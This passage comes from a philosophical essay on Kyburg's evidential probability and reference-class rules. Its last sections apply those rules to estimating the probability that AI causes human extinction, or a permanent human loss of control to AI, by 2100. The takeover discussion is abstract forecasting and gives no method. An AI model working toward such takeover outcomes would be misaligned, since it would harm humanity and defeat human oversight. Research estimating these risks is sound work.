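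By 1991 he had a general procedure. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, a 1991 paper that went online much later, describe it and propose a change to it. Their example is a hungry person who has found some berries that are red and soft. They grow in this region, and today is a rainy day. The person knows how often earlier berries of each kind were good to eat:

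- Red berries: [0.70, 0.90]
- Berries picked on rainy days: [0.30, 0.50]
- Berries from this region: [0.70, 0.75]
- Soft berries: [0.35, 0.45]

The person has no joint statistics and knows of no subset relations among the four classes, so the rules of richness and specificity don't eliminate any of the classes. The regional interval lies inside the red one and the soft interval lies inside the rainy-day one, but every other pair conflicts.

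Kyburg's 1991 procedure uses covers. The *cover* of a set of intervals is the smallest interval that contains them all. He returns the narrowest cover that does not conflict with any candidate. With four conflicting pairs there are four covers to try:

| Pair | Cover | Candidates that conflict with the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Regional and soft | [0.35, 0.75] | red, rainy-day |
| Regional and rainy-day | [0.30, 0.75] | red |
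| Red and soft | [0.35, 0.90] | rainy-day |
| Red and rainy-day | [0.30, 0.90] | none |

Only the cover of the red and rainy-day intervals passes, so the probability that the berries are good to eat is [0.30, 0.90]. This conclusion is weak, but it may be enough for a starving person deciding whether to eat them.

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg thought it weaker than necessary. In their modified procedure, the person forms the same four covers but then deletes the original intervals, so only the covers can conflict. [0.30, 0.75] and [0.35, 0.90] conflict, so [0.30, 0.90], which covers both, replaces them. That leaves two copies of [0.30, 0.90] and the regional-and-soft cover, [0.35, 0.75]. These nest, so the answer is the narrower one, [0.35, 0.75].

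The paper also gives a quicker way to reach the same result. It starts with the narrowest candidate and drops every interval that contains it, then repeats this with the next narrowest remaining interval until there are none to drop. The result is the cover of the intervals that remain. Here the red interval is dropped because it contains the regional one, and the rainy-day interval is dropped because it contains the soft one. The cover of the regional and soft intervals is [0.35, 0.75]. In effect, the modified procedure applies the strength rule to every interval, even when the narrower interval itself conflicts with another candidate.

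The difference can be much larger than in the berries example. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg take the candidates [0.3, 0.4], [0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7] and [0.4, 1]. Under the 1991 procedure, the two wide intervals conflict with every cover except [0, 1], so the result is the uninformative [0, 1]. Under the modified procedure, [0.3, 0.4] removes [0, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.7] removes [0.4, 1], which leaves [0.3, 0.7].

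They argue for the change on the grounds that a cover already contains the information in the intervals that produced it, so there is no need to consult those intervals again. They also imagine a group of advisers. In the berries case, one adviser knows only about the red and regional berries and says [0.70, 0.75], while another knows only about the soft and rainy-day berries and says [0.35, 0.45]. Both can accept the cover, [0.35, 0.75]. They concede that the advisers would not hold these opinions if each knew what the others knew. This weakens the argument a good deal, because the hungry person knows everything the advisers know.

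A better argument comes from adding the evidence one piece at a time. If the person knows only that the berries are red and local, the two intervals nest and the probability is [0.70, 0.75]. The person then finds that the berries are soft, which is evidence against them. The modified procedure gives [0.35, 0.75], but the 1991 procedure gives [0.35, 0.90], so the unfavorable evidence raises the upper limit from 0.75 to 0.90. This happens because the red interval, which had dropped out when the narrower local interval agreed with it, comes back once the interval for soft berries conflicts with both.

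One defence of the 1991 procedure is that the soft berries give the person a reason to doubt that the regional rate applies, and so to consider the other statistics again. But that would justify more caution in both directions, and it is hard to see why softness should make a success rate of 0.90 more credible than before. Under either procedure, the true rate among red, soft, local berries picked in the rain could lie outside the interval, as in the example of Flint the dachshund.

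### How the rules changed

The program Loui described in 1986 looked for the narrowest interval whose class was preferable to every class it conflicted with, usually because that class was a subset of the others. It did not use covers. If two classes conflicted and neither was a subset of the other, the program ignored both statistics and looked for a third class, which Loui supplied by combining the two.

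For the Quaker and Republican, imagine every pair made up of one Quaker and one Republican. Keep only the pairs in which both people are pacifists or neither is. The person in question, paired with himself, belongs to this class, because he is bound to agree with himself. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, both people are pacifists in 0.18 of all pairs and neither is in 0.08, so the share of pacifist pairs among those kept is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. In general, rates of *x* and *y* combine to give

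*xy* / (*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)).

When the rates are intervals, we apply the formula to the two lower limits and then to the two upper limits. Loui acknowledged that using classes of this kind assumes a form of independence.

Kyburg endorsed the method in 1987 but had dropped it by 1991. In their manual, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg attribute the change to "clear-cut counter examples", and the case of Mrs Jones can serve as one. If she lives in Rochester and has Polish ancestors, the formula combines the survival rates [0.930, 0.975] and [0.920, 0.950] into [0.993, 0.999]. Suppose women from the two classes are paired at random and survive at the lower rates. In every 10,000 pairs, both women live in 8,556 and both die in 56, so both live in 99.3% of the pairs whose outcomes match. The formula therefore makes Mrs Jones almost certain to live, although none of the three classes she belongs to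 has a survival rate above 97.5% and women of Polish extraction do worse than the national average. It treats any two rates above one half as reinforcing each other, which is reasonable if the normal rate is one half, but for women of fifty it is about 95%.

The method also had practical problems, because the number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each new class. Sixteen classes, none of which is a subset of another, give 65,519 combinations, which exceeds the manual's default limit of 62,350.

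The manual compares four versions of the procedure on the same data. An object belongs to four sets, with intervals [0.10, 0.20], [0.50, 0.54], [0.10, 0.53] and [0.10, 0.60], and the second set is a subset of the first. Loui's method returns [0.012, 0.665], which is wider than any of the four intervals. Two versions that discard some classes before combining the rest both return [0.10, 0.570]. The cover method returns [0.10, 0.54] because specificity removes the first set, the second and third intervals conflict and have that interval as their cover, and the fourth interval contains it.

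Kyburg also revised his list of rules. His late-1980s paper has a subset principle, which became specificity, and a Bayesian principle, which became richness. It also has a supersample principle, which requires using all the data. If someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times, the statistic from the first 100 tosses is irrelevant. Kyburg thought these three principles were enough for exact frequencies, and he added a strength principle to deal with intervals. The later lists have no separate supersample principle.

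The version that belongs with the 2001 book has three rules: richness, specificity and precision (also called strength). *Semantics for Interval Probabilities* summarises them as three principles for disregarding reference classes, after which one takes the cover of the remaining intervals. The summary doesn't give enough detail to settle the berries case. If precision removes every interval that contains a narrower one, it removes the red and rainy-day intervals, and the answer is [0.35, 0.75], as in the modified procedure.

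Haenni and colleagues give an exact definition that leads to the other answer. They define a *difference set* as a group of candidates that includes every candidate in conflict with any of its members. The probability is the shortest cover of any difference set, which they call the *minimal cover under difference*. For the berries, a difference set that contains the regional interval must also contain the soft and rainy-day intervals, because they conflict with it. Those conflict with the red interval, so the set must contain that too. Starting from any other interval also leads to all four, and their cover is [0.30, 0.90].

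This definition always selects the same interval as the 1991 procedure. If an interval conflicts with no candidate, then each candidate either lies inside it or contains it. A candidate inside it cannot conflict with one that contains it, so the candidates inside form a difference set. Conversely, a candidate that is not in a difference set nests with every member of the set, so it also nests with their cover.

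The table compares the versions on four cases. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg worked out both cover procedures for the berries and the four intervals. The other figures are new calculations.

| Case | Combined classes (Loui) | 1991 cover and minimal cover under difference (Haenni and colleagues) | Modified cover (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker and Republican | 0.69 | [0.20, 0.90] | [0.20, 0.90] |
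| Mrs Jones, Rochester and Polish | [0.993, 0.999] | [0.920, 0.975] | [0.920, 0.975] |
| Berries | [0.56, 0.96] | [0.30, 0.90] | [0.35, 0.75] |
| [0.3, 0.4], [0, 0.5], [0.4, 0.7], [0.4, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.3, 0.7] |

The two cover procedures can give different intervals only if some candidates conflict and others nest. Even then, they give the same interval if the narrowest candidates extend as far in each direction as the wider ones. Otherwise, the modified procedure gives a narrower interval that lies inside the 1991 one.

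The versions also differ on whether a class removed by specificity can still rule out other classes. In another example from the manual, an object belongs to A, B and C, with intervals [0.10, 0.20], [0.30, 0.40] and [0.15, 0.45], and C is a subset of A. The program returned C's interval. It rejected B because B conflicts with A and is not a subset of A, even though specificity had already removed A in favor of C. Under the definition of Haenni and colleagues, A has no further effect once it is removed, so only B and C are left. B's interval lies inside C's, so the answer is [0.30, 0.40].

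## Objections to the rules and Kyburg's replies

Kyburg revised his method for combining conflicting statistics but kept the strength rule despite criticism. Critics also object that his probabilities change in the wrong way when a person learns something new, and that his results depend on which reference classes he allows.

### Should a poorly measured class lose?

Mrs Jones, the fifty-year-old from the previous section, lives in Rochester, but if nobody knows anything about her ancestors, the strength rule gives her the national survival rate. Critics appeal to Kyburg's own principle that a probability should depend on everything known about the event. The insurer knows where Mrs Jones lives, and the rule excludes this fact only because too few women of fifty live there to measure their survival rate precisely. A shortage of data about Rochester is not evidence that Rochester resembles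 the rest of the country. The critics conclude that the insurer should use the Rochester interval, even though it is wide.

Kyburg defended the rule with the similar case of a Mormon who applies for life insurance. He argued that the insurer can still base the premium on a broader class unless it knows that Mormons die at a different rate, and it knows this only if the intervals for the two classes conflict. If the Mormon interval merely contains the general one, adding it to the evidence doesn't change the argument "so much as it weakens it". Suppose the insurer has good reason to expect a death rate of about 0.5%, then hears that the rate among Mormons is between 0% and 3%. This gives it no reason to raise or lower the premium.

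Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, reject reference classes altogether, but one of their examples supports Kyburg. In it, someone knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. If the narrower class always took precedence, the probability that a magpie called Tweety chirps would be [0, 0.99]. If the person knew slightly less, so that the magpie interval was [0, 1], everybody would ignore it and use [0.7, 0.8]. It would be very odd if learning that at most 99% of magpies chirp made the conclusion about Tweety so much less precise. The strength rule gives [0.7, 0.8] in both cases.

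The strength rule does much worse in an urn example that Thorn adapted from Stone (1987), *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen*. Of all the balls in urns made by the ACME company, 51% are red. Ball *b* is in an ACME urn that holds exactly 100 balls, so with no other evidence the probability that *b* is red is 0.51. Somebody then inspects the urn under lighting that shows only whether a ball is white, and counts 49 white balls. The urn therefore contains at most 51 red balls, and perhaps far fewer, because some of the non-white balls may be blue or green. But the resulting interval, [0, 0.51], contains 0.51, so the strength rule discards the evidence from the urn and the probability stays at 0.51.

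Kyburg's rule for bets shows the mistake. If the probability is 0.51, the owner of a ticket that pays a dollar when *b* is red should not sell it for less than 51 cents. But the ticket is worth 51 cents only if every ball that isn't white is red, and less otherwise. Kyburg said that vaguer data only weaken an argument, but here they are a reason to lower the probability.

Thorn argues that the general rate doesn't apply because the person knows too much about the urn. He compares what the person knows about the narrow class with what they would know about an arbitrary group of the same size from the broad class. For all anyone knows, an arbitrary group of a hundred ACME balls could have more than 51 red ones, but this urn can't. When the narrow class contains only *b*, there is no difference, since nobody knows more about *b* than about any other single ball. Thorn can therefore ignore the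 one-member class, as Kyburg wanted to, without ignoring the urn.

### Estimating the rate in the narrow class

That still leaves the question of what number to use for *b*. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn asks why anybody should prefer narrow classes, which most writers had taken for granted, and answers that they make forecasts more accurate. Suppose 20 of the 50 people in one town have some condition, and 40 of the 50 people in another. If a forecaster gives everybody a 60% chance, the squared errors add up to 24. If she says 40% in the first town and 80% in the second, they add up to 20. Thorn proves that, in general, no forecaster who gives the same probability to any two people she cannot tell apart can beat the rates in the narrowest classes, provided that the scoring method never gives her a reason to report a figure she doesn't believe.

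The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the exact rate in every class and makes a prediction about every member. Like the statistical tools that Roth and Tolbert discuss, it guarantees accuracy over a population but not for Mrs Jones in particular.

When the rate in the narrow class is uncertain, Thorn uses the broad class to estimate it and bases the probability on that estimate. In his example, Company B has 100 soldiers, 25 of them non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its command unit of ten, which contains either two or three of these officers. There are C(25,2) × C(75,8) ten-soldier groups with exactly two officers and C(25,3) × C(75,7) with exactly three, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of all the groups with two or three, 52.6% have two. Thorn treats the command unit as an arbitrary one of these groups, so the expected share of officers is 0.526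 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.3, or about 0.247. (He prints 0.2485 because of an arithmetic slip.) Kyburg's answer would be 0.25, because the command unit's interval, [0.2, 0.3], contains the company's rate.

The two methods give nearly the same result for Company B but different results for the ACME urn. Among all groups of 100 balls from a very large stock that is 51% red, those with at most 51 red balls contain 47.3 red balls on average. By Thorn's method, the probability that *b* is red therefore falls from 0.51 to about 0.47. This figure and the other estimates for the urn are new calculations.

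Even 0.47 may be too high, because the calculation uses only the limit of 51 red balls and doesn't account for how common white balls are. Let *w* be the share of ACME balls that are white, and suppose the urn is a random sample of ACME balls. Each of the 51 balls that aren't white is then red with probability 0.51/(1 − *w*), so the expected share of red balls in the urn is 0.26/(1 − *w*). If white balls are rare, this is about 0.26. If every ACME ball is red or white, it is 0.51. Nobody knows *w*, so a cautious person might give the interval [0.26, 0.51], with Kyburg's figure at the top.

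Thorn's method also needs the premise that the command unit is no more likely to be one group of ten than another. Real command units are not random groups of soldiers, and anyone familiar with armies would expect them to contain more officers. Kyburg refused to make such assumptions. He called it "generally unwarranted" to assume that a subclass has the same rate as the whole class, and he stressed that the strength rule adds no such statement to the evidence. Under the rule, people count only the possible worlds in which the statement would be true. This distinction seems to make little practical difference, because an insurer who counts only the worlds in which Mormons die at the general rate will charge the same as one who believes that they do.

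Perhaps Kyburg could reach Thorn's answer for the urn by his own rules. His reference classes may consist of pairs, and one such class contains every pair of a group of 100 ACME balls with at most 51 red ones and a single ball from that group. The urn and *b* form such a pair, and the single ball is red in 47.3% of the pairs. This rate conflicts with the 51% among pairs drawn from all groups of 100, and under the specificity rule the 47.3% would prevail. But if Kyburg allows these pairs, similar pairs will override the strength rule almost everywhere, and if he excludes them, he needs a reason.

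Later work has not settled the conflict between narrow reference classes and precise ones. Christian Wallmann proposed a Bayesian solution in 2017. One standard Bayesian approach uses both classes at once. In the earlier invented example, the class had a rate of 50%, 60 of 100 members of its subclass had the target property, and a stricter acceptance level made Kyburg's answer jump from one class to the other. A Bayesian would first find out how much the rate varies among subclasses of this sort. If subclasses typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, the estimate for this one is about 55%. If they typically differ by about 15 points, it is about 59%. The estimate changes smoothly as the sample grows, so it never jumps from one class to the other.

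Kyburg need not object to this where people have a record of how subclasses vary. The joint statistics are then known, and under the richness rule people should use them. An insurer with survival figures for hundreds of cities has such a record for Mrs Jones. The strength rule matters most for people without one, for whom the Bayesian answer depends on a guess about how much subclasses usually differ.

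### Levi and conditionalization

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, made a different objection in the late 1970s. He argued that Kyburg's probabilities violate *conditionalization*. Under this rule, which most Bayesians accept, a person who learns E, and nothing else, should change the probability of H to the probability that H previously had given E. Levi and Kyburg argued for years about an example in which Petersen is a Swede, the share of Protestants among Swedes is 0.9, and H is the sentence "Petersen is a Protestant".

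This reconstruction adds some figures to make the problem clearer. Karin knows that Petersen lives in Malmö and that the share of Protestants among Swedes in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%, but she does not know which. The table shows what she should believe under Kyburg's rules now and after each thing she might learn.

| What Karin learns about Malmö | Interval for Malmö | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
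| Nothing more | [0.85, 0.95] | 0.90 |
| The rate is not 95% | [0.85, 0.91] | 0.90 |
| The rate is not 91% | [0.85, 0.95] | 0.90 |
| The rate is not 85% | [0.91, 0.95] | [0.91, 0.95] |
| The rate is 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The rate is 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The rate is 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, the interval for Malmö contains 0.90, so the strength rule selects the national rate. In the other rows it doesn't, so the specificity rule selects the Malmö rate.

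Suppose Kyburg's rules give Karin a probability of 0.90 for H today, and she is about to find out whether the rate in Malmö is 95%. Her probability for H will be 0.95 if it is and 0.90 if it isn't. Under conditionalization, her probability today must be the average of these two figures, weighted by how probable each answer is. That average is 0.90 only if she is already certain that the rate is not 95%. By the same argument, with figures of 0.91 and 0.90, she must also be certain that the rate is not 91%. That leaves only 85%, in which case her probability for H should be 0.85 rather than 0.90. So no assignment of probabilities to the three rates fits all of the answers in the table.

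The violation can cost her money. Because Karin's probability for H is 0.90, Kyburg's rule for bets allows her to sell a one-dollar ticket on H today for 90 cents. If she learns tomorrow that the rate in Malmö is 95%, the rule allows her to buy the ticket back for 95 cents. If she learns that it isn't, she may buy it back for 90 cents. With these trades, she either loses five cents or breaks even. The rule permits them but doesn't require them.

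Levi's argument assumes that Karin already has a probability for each of the three rates, which she can use to take a weighted average. Kyburg can deny this. Nobody drew Malmö from a list of towns with known rates, so no frequency supplies the weights. A Bayesian would take them from Karin's own opinion, but Kyburg wanted the evidence to determine the probability. He therefore gave up conditionalization as a general rule. On his view, whenever the body of knowledge changes, a person applies the rules for choosing reference classes again, without using the old probabilities. If somebody had picked Malmö by lot from towns with known rates, Karin would have the joint distribution, and Kyburg's answer would agree with conditionalization. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos later argued against the rule in general in *Against Conditionalization* (1989).

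In *Kyburg on Random Designators*, Levi gives his own rule for choosing a reference class, which is to use what one knows about chances under the most specific description known to be true of the event. If Levi tosses a coin at a certain time in room 728 of Philosophy Hall, the relevant chance is that of heads on a toss by Levi, in that room, at that time. To use the coin's ordinary chance of heads, one has to know that the room, the time and the tosser make no difference.

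Everybody does know that for the coin. Petersen's case is harder. The most specific description of him includes his town, age, job and parents, and nobody knows the rate of Protestants among Swedes who fit all of these. Kyburg replied in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* that Levi's principle leads to trivial results if applied generally. Thorn agrees that Levi asks for too much. On Levi's account, a direct inference is legitimate only when the case is a trial of a process with known chances. Levi therefore couldn't assign 0.51 to the ACME ball even before anybody looked into the urn.

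Levi wants proof that a detail is irrelevant before anyone ignores it, while Kyburg ignores it until statistics show that it matters. Kyburg's policy can expose Karin to a small loss, but Levi's lets her say almost nothing about Petersen unless she adds her own opinions. The objection is logically sound, and it remains a serious problem for anyone who thinks that conditionalization is part of being rational. Peden does not think it is decisive. His 2017 thesis challenges the view that Bayesian probability is the best basis for a theory of evidence, and defends Kyburg's theory as a neglected alternative.

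### Which classes count

Kyburg's results also depend on his list of admissible classes, and the strength rule makes that list more important. Thorn gives an example adapted from the philosopher John Pollock. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. Someone who doesn't know whether sea tortoises can fly wants to know whether Herman, a sea tortoise, can. Herman belongs to the class "birds or sea tortoises". At least nine in every eleven members of this class can fly, so its interval is [9/11, 1]. This interval lies within the one for sea tortoises, [0, 1], so the strength rule selects the narrower interval and makes the probability that Herman can fly at least 9/11, or about 82%.

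Kyburg's ban on "or" classes blocks this conclusion, but Thorn calls the ban ad hoc. Bacchus and colleagues add that it excludes good evidence. Their example is Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease they describe as occurring only among babies of two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. They suppose that 2% of babies in the combined group have it. A doctor who knows only the combined figure should surely use it for a baby from either population, but the ban rules this out because the figure describes an "or" class.

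Thorn's comparison with an arbitrary subgroup distinguishes the two cases. In Herman's case, people know that at least 90% of the birds can fly. If they removed an arbitrary group as numerous as the tortoises from the combined class, they would know only that at least 80% of the rest could fly. They know more about the birds than they would about an arbitrary group of the same size, so the combined rate doesn't apply to Herman. The doctor knows nothing about either population separately, so the combined rate of 2% still applies. Thorn's test improves on a list, and Kyburg could have adopted it without changing much else.

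Kyburg's approach still depends on language, which he thought no theory could avoid. He argued that anyone who assigns probabilities either introduces a subjective measure or adopts some method of counting, and he preferred counting. Counting keeps personal opinion out of the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to count.

The *random-worlds* method of Bacchus and colleagues needs no reference classes, so it does not have to bar any. They consider every possible world for a fixed number of individuals, where a world settles every fact about those individuals that the language can express. They treat these worlds as equally probable and discard those that do not fit the evidence. The probability of a sentence is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true, as the number of individuals grows very large. The method obeys conditionalization because learning something new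 only discards more worlds. Kyburg also counts worlds, but his rules first select which ones to count.

Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease affects 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but nobody has figures for people with both traits. They say that Kyburg's system returns [0, 1] for Fred, and they object that conflicting evidence is no reason to give up completely. The criticism fits Kyburg's earlier treatment of conflicting classes, but the cover procedure he had introduced by 1991 gives [0.09, 0.15].

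The random-worlds figures in the next table are new calculations. They use a result that Bacchus and colleagues discuss. For simple evidence like this, nearly all the remaining worlds contain the same mix of people, which is the most even mix the statistics allow, known as the maximum-entropy distribution.

| Evidence and vocabulary | Kyburg's cover | Random worlds |
|---|---|---|
| The two rates, 15% and 9% | [0.09, 0.15] | 0.05 |
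| The same, with nine terms for a healthy heart | [0.09, 0.15] | 0.12 |
| The two rates, plus a rate of 5% in the whole population | [0.09, 0.15] | 0.25 |

The first answer looks absurd because it gives Fred a lower risk of heart disease than the average smoker or the average person with high cholesterol. It comes from the fact that, without any statistics, half of all people have heart disease in a typical world. Both 15% and 9% are below half, so each trait counts as evidence that Fred is healthy. Loui's formula for combining two classes, which Kyburg abandoned, has the same bias and gives 0.02.

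The starting figure of one half comes from the vocabulary, which has one term for heart disease and one for its absence. Suppose a cardiologist's language has one term for heart disease and nine for different kinds of healthy heart, and exactly one of the ten applies to each person. Only a tenth of people in a typical world now have heart disease before any statistics come in, and Fred's probability rises to 0.12. The doctors have the same evidence and disagree only because one of them has more words. Thorn makes the related complaint that the results of the random-worlds method are sensitive to how people represent the evidence.

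Kyburg's interval doesn't change when the cardiologist adds words for a healthy heart, but it also doesn't change when we learn the population rate, which is a serious weakness. If only 5% of all people get heart disease, each of Fred's traits is associated with an above-average risk. Random worlds combines them by multiplying the odds for the two classes and dividing by the odds for the population: (0.15/0.85) × (0.09/0.91) ÷ (0.05/0.95) = 0.33, which is a probability of 0.25. Kyburg's specificity rule discards the population rate because the two narrower classes conflict with it. That leaves [0.09, 0.15], and by his rule for bets it would be a mistake to pay 16 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if Fred gets heart disease, though most doctors would happily pay that.

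Kyburg could answer that 0.25 depends on an unchecked assumption about how the two traits combine, but he has no better evidence for excluding 0.25 from his own interval.

Some defenders of formal theories still hope to avoid dependence on the choice of vocabulary. In his thesis, Peden disputes the common view that Goodman's puzzle about "grue" makes purely formal theories of induction untenable, and his answer concerns the reliability of the evidence. Statistics can also reduce the problem. Once the evidence includes the population rate of 5%, the random-worlds answer is 0.25 for both doctors, regardless of the number of terms for a healthy heart. The choice of words most affects the probability of events for which nobody has a population rate.

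## Whether AI catastrophe belongs to any reference class

Some critics think that no record of past cases bears on AI catastrophe at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability only by induction from past cases, deduction from a reliable model of the world, or personal judgment. Induction needs a reference class, and for existential risk from AI, they write, "there is no reference class, as it is an event like no other".

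They place uncertain events on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which insurers can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. But the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that its exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. He thought even events like this have usable reference classes.

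Narayanan and Kapoor reject the three reference classes that people have proposed for human extinction from AI: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, because people have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones.

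The essay *Not Even Wrong*, from the Cosmos Institute, extends the objection to people who treat probability as personal belief. It cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that they have a reference class problem too, because they must decide what kind of event they are judging. Human extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and according to the essay, there is no principled way to choose between them.

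### Kyburg on unique events

In *Objective Probabilities*, Kyburg (1989) gave two replies to the same objection about a different disaster, the meltdown of an Indian plutonium plant. The objection was that no one could find an objective probability of a meltdown, because there is only one such plant and its design is unique.

Kyburg's "long answer" was to divide a nuclear meltdown into the failures that would cause it. The plant melts down if and only if the cooling system or the rod control system fails, and engineers can break these failures down further until they reach parts with recorded failure rates. In his example, gate valves like those in the plant fail about once in ten thousand hours of use.

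This reply doesn't carry over well to AI. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe researchers who do something similar for other unprecedented disasters, treating them as chains of events that have each happened before. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their figures differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. For AI, there is no record of the steps that matter most. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sketch a path from a hazardous use of AI through large-scale spread and failed intervention to an irrecoverable catastrophe, and they stress that each step needs its own evidence. They also warn that blocking one path leaves others open. An engineer can list the ways a plant melts down, but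 nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could kill everyone, so we can't say that AI would do so if and only if one of the listed paths occurred.

Kyburg's other reply is stronger. He imagines a newly minted coin that he will toss once and then melt. The share of heads among all tosses of this coin is either 0 or 1, which doesn't help in estimating the chance of heads. But the toss is also the next toss that Kyburg makes, and there is plenty of evidence about coin tosses. Every event is unique in its details but also belongs to many kinds, so uniqueness alone does not deprive it of a reference class.

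Taken literally, the claim that AI extinction belongs to no class is false. It would be a case of a technology harming people, of a species dying out and of a prediction coming true. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". Kyburg likewise ended his paper by calling the contrast between repeatable and unique events "a difference of degree, and not of kind". They differ on how to treat a poor match. Narayanan and Kapoor discard a class when its members are too unlike the case. Kyburg's rules contain no test of likeness, and they exclude a class only because of another statistic. That is sensible for coins, where a bad class soon conflicts with a better one, but with AI there may be no better statistic to rule out the bad class.

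If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no class with a useful record applies, no class gives a narrower interval than the class that contains only this event, so under the strength rule the probability is [0, 1]. That interval supports neither high nor low estimates of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters inflate the risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. Such biases are a reason to give a forecast of 10% little weight, but without a reference class there is no statistical basis for thinking that the true risk is lower.

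On the missing principle for choosing a reference class, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates a metaphysical problem from a practical one. The metaphysical problem is which class fixes an event's probability, if the event has a single true probability. The practical problem is which class to use. Kyburg's theory avoids the metaphysical problem because his probabilities are relative to a body of knowledge. His rules are an attempt to solve the practical problem, and they can be applied once someone has stated the event exactly and listed its classes.

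### Choosing the target

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Forecasters on the Metaculus website put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five percentage points to AI.

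There are at least three serious candidates for the target property:

- **Extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Permanent loss of control.** Humanity loses its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might survive this, and even prosper.
- **Mass death.** AI kills a large part of humanity, but the survivors may recover.

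The number of catastrophes in a reference class depends on which outcome is counted. No technology has caused human extinction, but several have caused mass death, including firearms and cigarettes, which have each killed many millions of people. Chickens lost control of their lives to humans long ago but are in no danger of dying out, so their case is a catastrophe if the outcome is loss of control but not if it is extinction.

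Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for AI that surpasses humans. These classes gave probabilities of human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted them. For the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, they gave 5% to 60%. He did not apply Kyburg's rules, and he chose the weights for his averages partly by intuition.

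From here on, *AI catastrophe* means that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100, whether the AI acts on its own or on somebody's orders. Extinction is the most sharply defined of the three targets. The date matches the Metaculus question and a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. This definition leaves out much that people reasonably fear. Extinction entails both of the broader outcomes, so each is at least as probable by 2100 and may be much more probable.

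### Three routes to one sentence

Let S be the sentence "AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100". Under the equivalence principle, statistics about different kinds of object can bear on S, just as statistics about coin tosses bear on whether a friend goes to the movies if he decides by flipping a coin. The table lists three objects, the statement that places each in a class, and the statistic for that class in Kyburg's notation. The limits p and q are whatever values the record supports.

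| Object | Membership | Statistic | S is true if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI is a dangerous technology | %x(x causes human extinction within 74 years, x is a dangerous technology, p₁, q₁) | AI causes human extinction within 74 years |
| Humanity | Humanity is a species that meets a more capable newcomer, AI | %x(x soon dies out because of the newcomer, x is a species that meets a more capable newcomer, p₂, q₂) | Humanity soon dies out because of AI |
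| The sentence "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" | This sentence is a prediction that humanity will end by a stated date | %x(x comes true, x is a prediction that humanity will end by a stated date, p₃, q₃) | The prediction comes true |

Each row needs all of its parts, including a statistic for the reference class and a statement that AI catastrophe belongs to that class. If the membership statement is missing, the statistic doesn't apply to AI catastrophe. If only the statistic is missing, the evidential probability is the interval [0, 1].

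The period from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, which causes a different problem in each row. Nuclear weapons have existed for longer than that, but genetic engineering dates only from the 1970s. A strict count would leave it out because it has not yet existed for 74 years. A looser count would include every dangerous technology so far and treat a clean record to date as a completed trial, which would make the class larger and its record a little too reassuring.

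"Soon" is much harder to define for species. Freitas-Groff uses the large animals that died out after humans arrived, over a period from about 38,000 BCE to about 2,000 BCE. He assumes that superhuman AI would act faster than people did, so he uses estimates of computing power to convert those 36,000 years into a shorter period for AI. The conversion is a guess, but leaving it out would mean guessing that AI acts at the same pace as Stone Age hunters.

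Predictions don't have this problem because each one includes a date, and the only requirement is that the date has passed.

The three classes contain species, technologies and predictions, so none is a subset of another. Kyburg's extension of the specificity rule to different kinds of object requires statistics that connect them, and nobody has statistics that connect species with predictions. The rule will therefore not choose among the three intervals if they conflict.

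### Which memberships are known?

A membership statement has to reach the acceptance level before its class counts, so one that is merely plausible doesn't qualify.

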